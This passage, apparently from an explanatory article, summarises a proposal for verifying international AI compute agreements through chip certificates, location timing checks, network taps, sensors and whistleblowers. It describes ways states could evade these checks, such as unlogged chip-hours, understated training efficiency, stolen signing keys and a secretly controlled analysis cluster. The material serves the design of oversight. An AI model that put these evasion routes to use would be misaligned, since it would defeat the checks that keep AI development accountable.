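The chip layer would use hardware-backed workload certificates. Ansari's version covers individual replies and ties each output to the input, the model's weights and the configuration of the trusted execution environment (TEE). An inspector could check a certificate without receiving the weights. For states, the chips would also have to keep traces of training and other large jobs for confidential analysis.

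Certificates don't show what chips were doing during the hours they don't cover. In a 30-day month, a data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours (10,000 chips × 720 hours). If its certificates cover 6.5 million, the remaining 700,000 could have been idle time, repairs or a secret training run. Inspectors need other evidence to tell these apart.

Current AI chips already offer secure start-up and confidential computing, but Baker and colleagues list several missing pieces:

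- a method for identifying the code, models and data on a chip even if the operator tries to disguise them;
- a way to scan a finished chip and confirm that its physical layout matches the published design, so that inspectors can find hidden backdoors;
- open, thoroughly vetted designs for secure start-up, confidential computing and protection against tampering;
- adoption of those designs by the makers of leading AI chips.

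Some existing chips might have to be replaced. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that on-chip controls in general would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough chips had them. That adds up to between five and a half and eight years.

The paper also describes a check that could show where a machine is, which a standard quote doesn't. Trusted servers at known locations send a chip a challenge and time its signed answer. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the answer returns within 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,500 kilometres away. An operator who delays the answer only makes the chip seem farther away. The check fails if someone has stolen the chip's key and answers from a machine closer to the server.

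### Why the proposal doesn't rely on chips alone

A state that buys foreign chips may suspect that the maker added a backdoor or gave the signing keys to its home government. Others could suspect the same of a state that makes its own chips. Network taps and sensors provide evidence from separate devices that both sides could inspect, and engineers could fit some to existing machines.

To use this evidence, inspectors would repeat part of the declared work and compare the results. They would also compare the total computing power the declared work required with the amount the sensors suggest the data centre delivered. The second comparison depends on knowing how efficiently the work could run. Suppose a state reports that a training run used 30% of its chips' theoretical speed, when it could have reached 40%. The state could finish the run in three-quarters of the reported time and use the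 rest for secret work, while every chip appeared busy throughout. Baker and colleagues list better estimates of achievable efficiency among the problems still to solve.

They describe the six layers as largely independent and say that a complete version of any one could verify compliance by itself. The technical layers may share more weaknesses than this suggests. Taps and sensors would probably both need a small computing cluster that all sides trust to analyse the evidence. If one side secretly controlled that cluster, it could falsify the results of both layers.

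Whistleblower programmes and interviews need little new technology, so states could introduce them first. Their success depends on how many people know about a violation and whether any of them will talk. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the chip, tap and sensor layers until there has been substantial progress in research, pilot projects and tests that deliberately try to defeat those layers.

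Verification also creates risks. Inspectors might steal model weights or trade secrets, and a chip that can report violations might also let a foreign government switch it off. The proposal therefore limits inspections to very large computing projects, favours methods that keep the data confidential, and suggests requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

No technical layer can force a state to cooperate, but an agreement can make refusal itself a violation, so that a state cannot avoid the consequences by withholding evidence. Nuclear non-proliferation is a precedent, where other countries can treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign that a state is breaking the rules.
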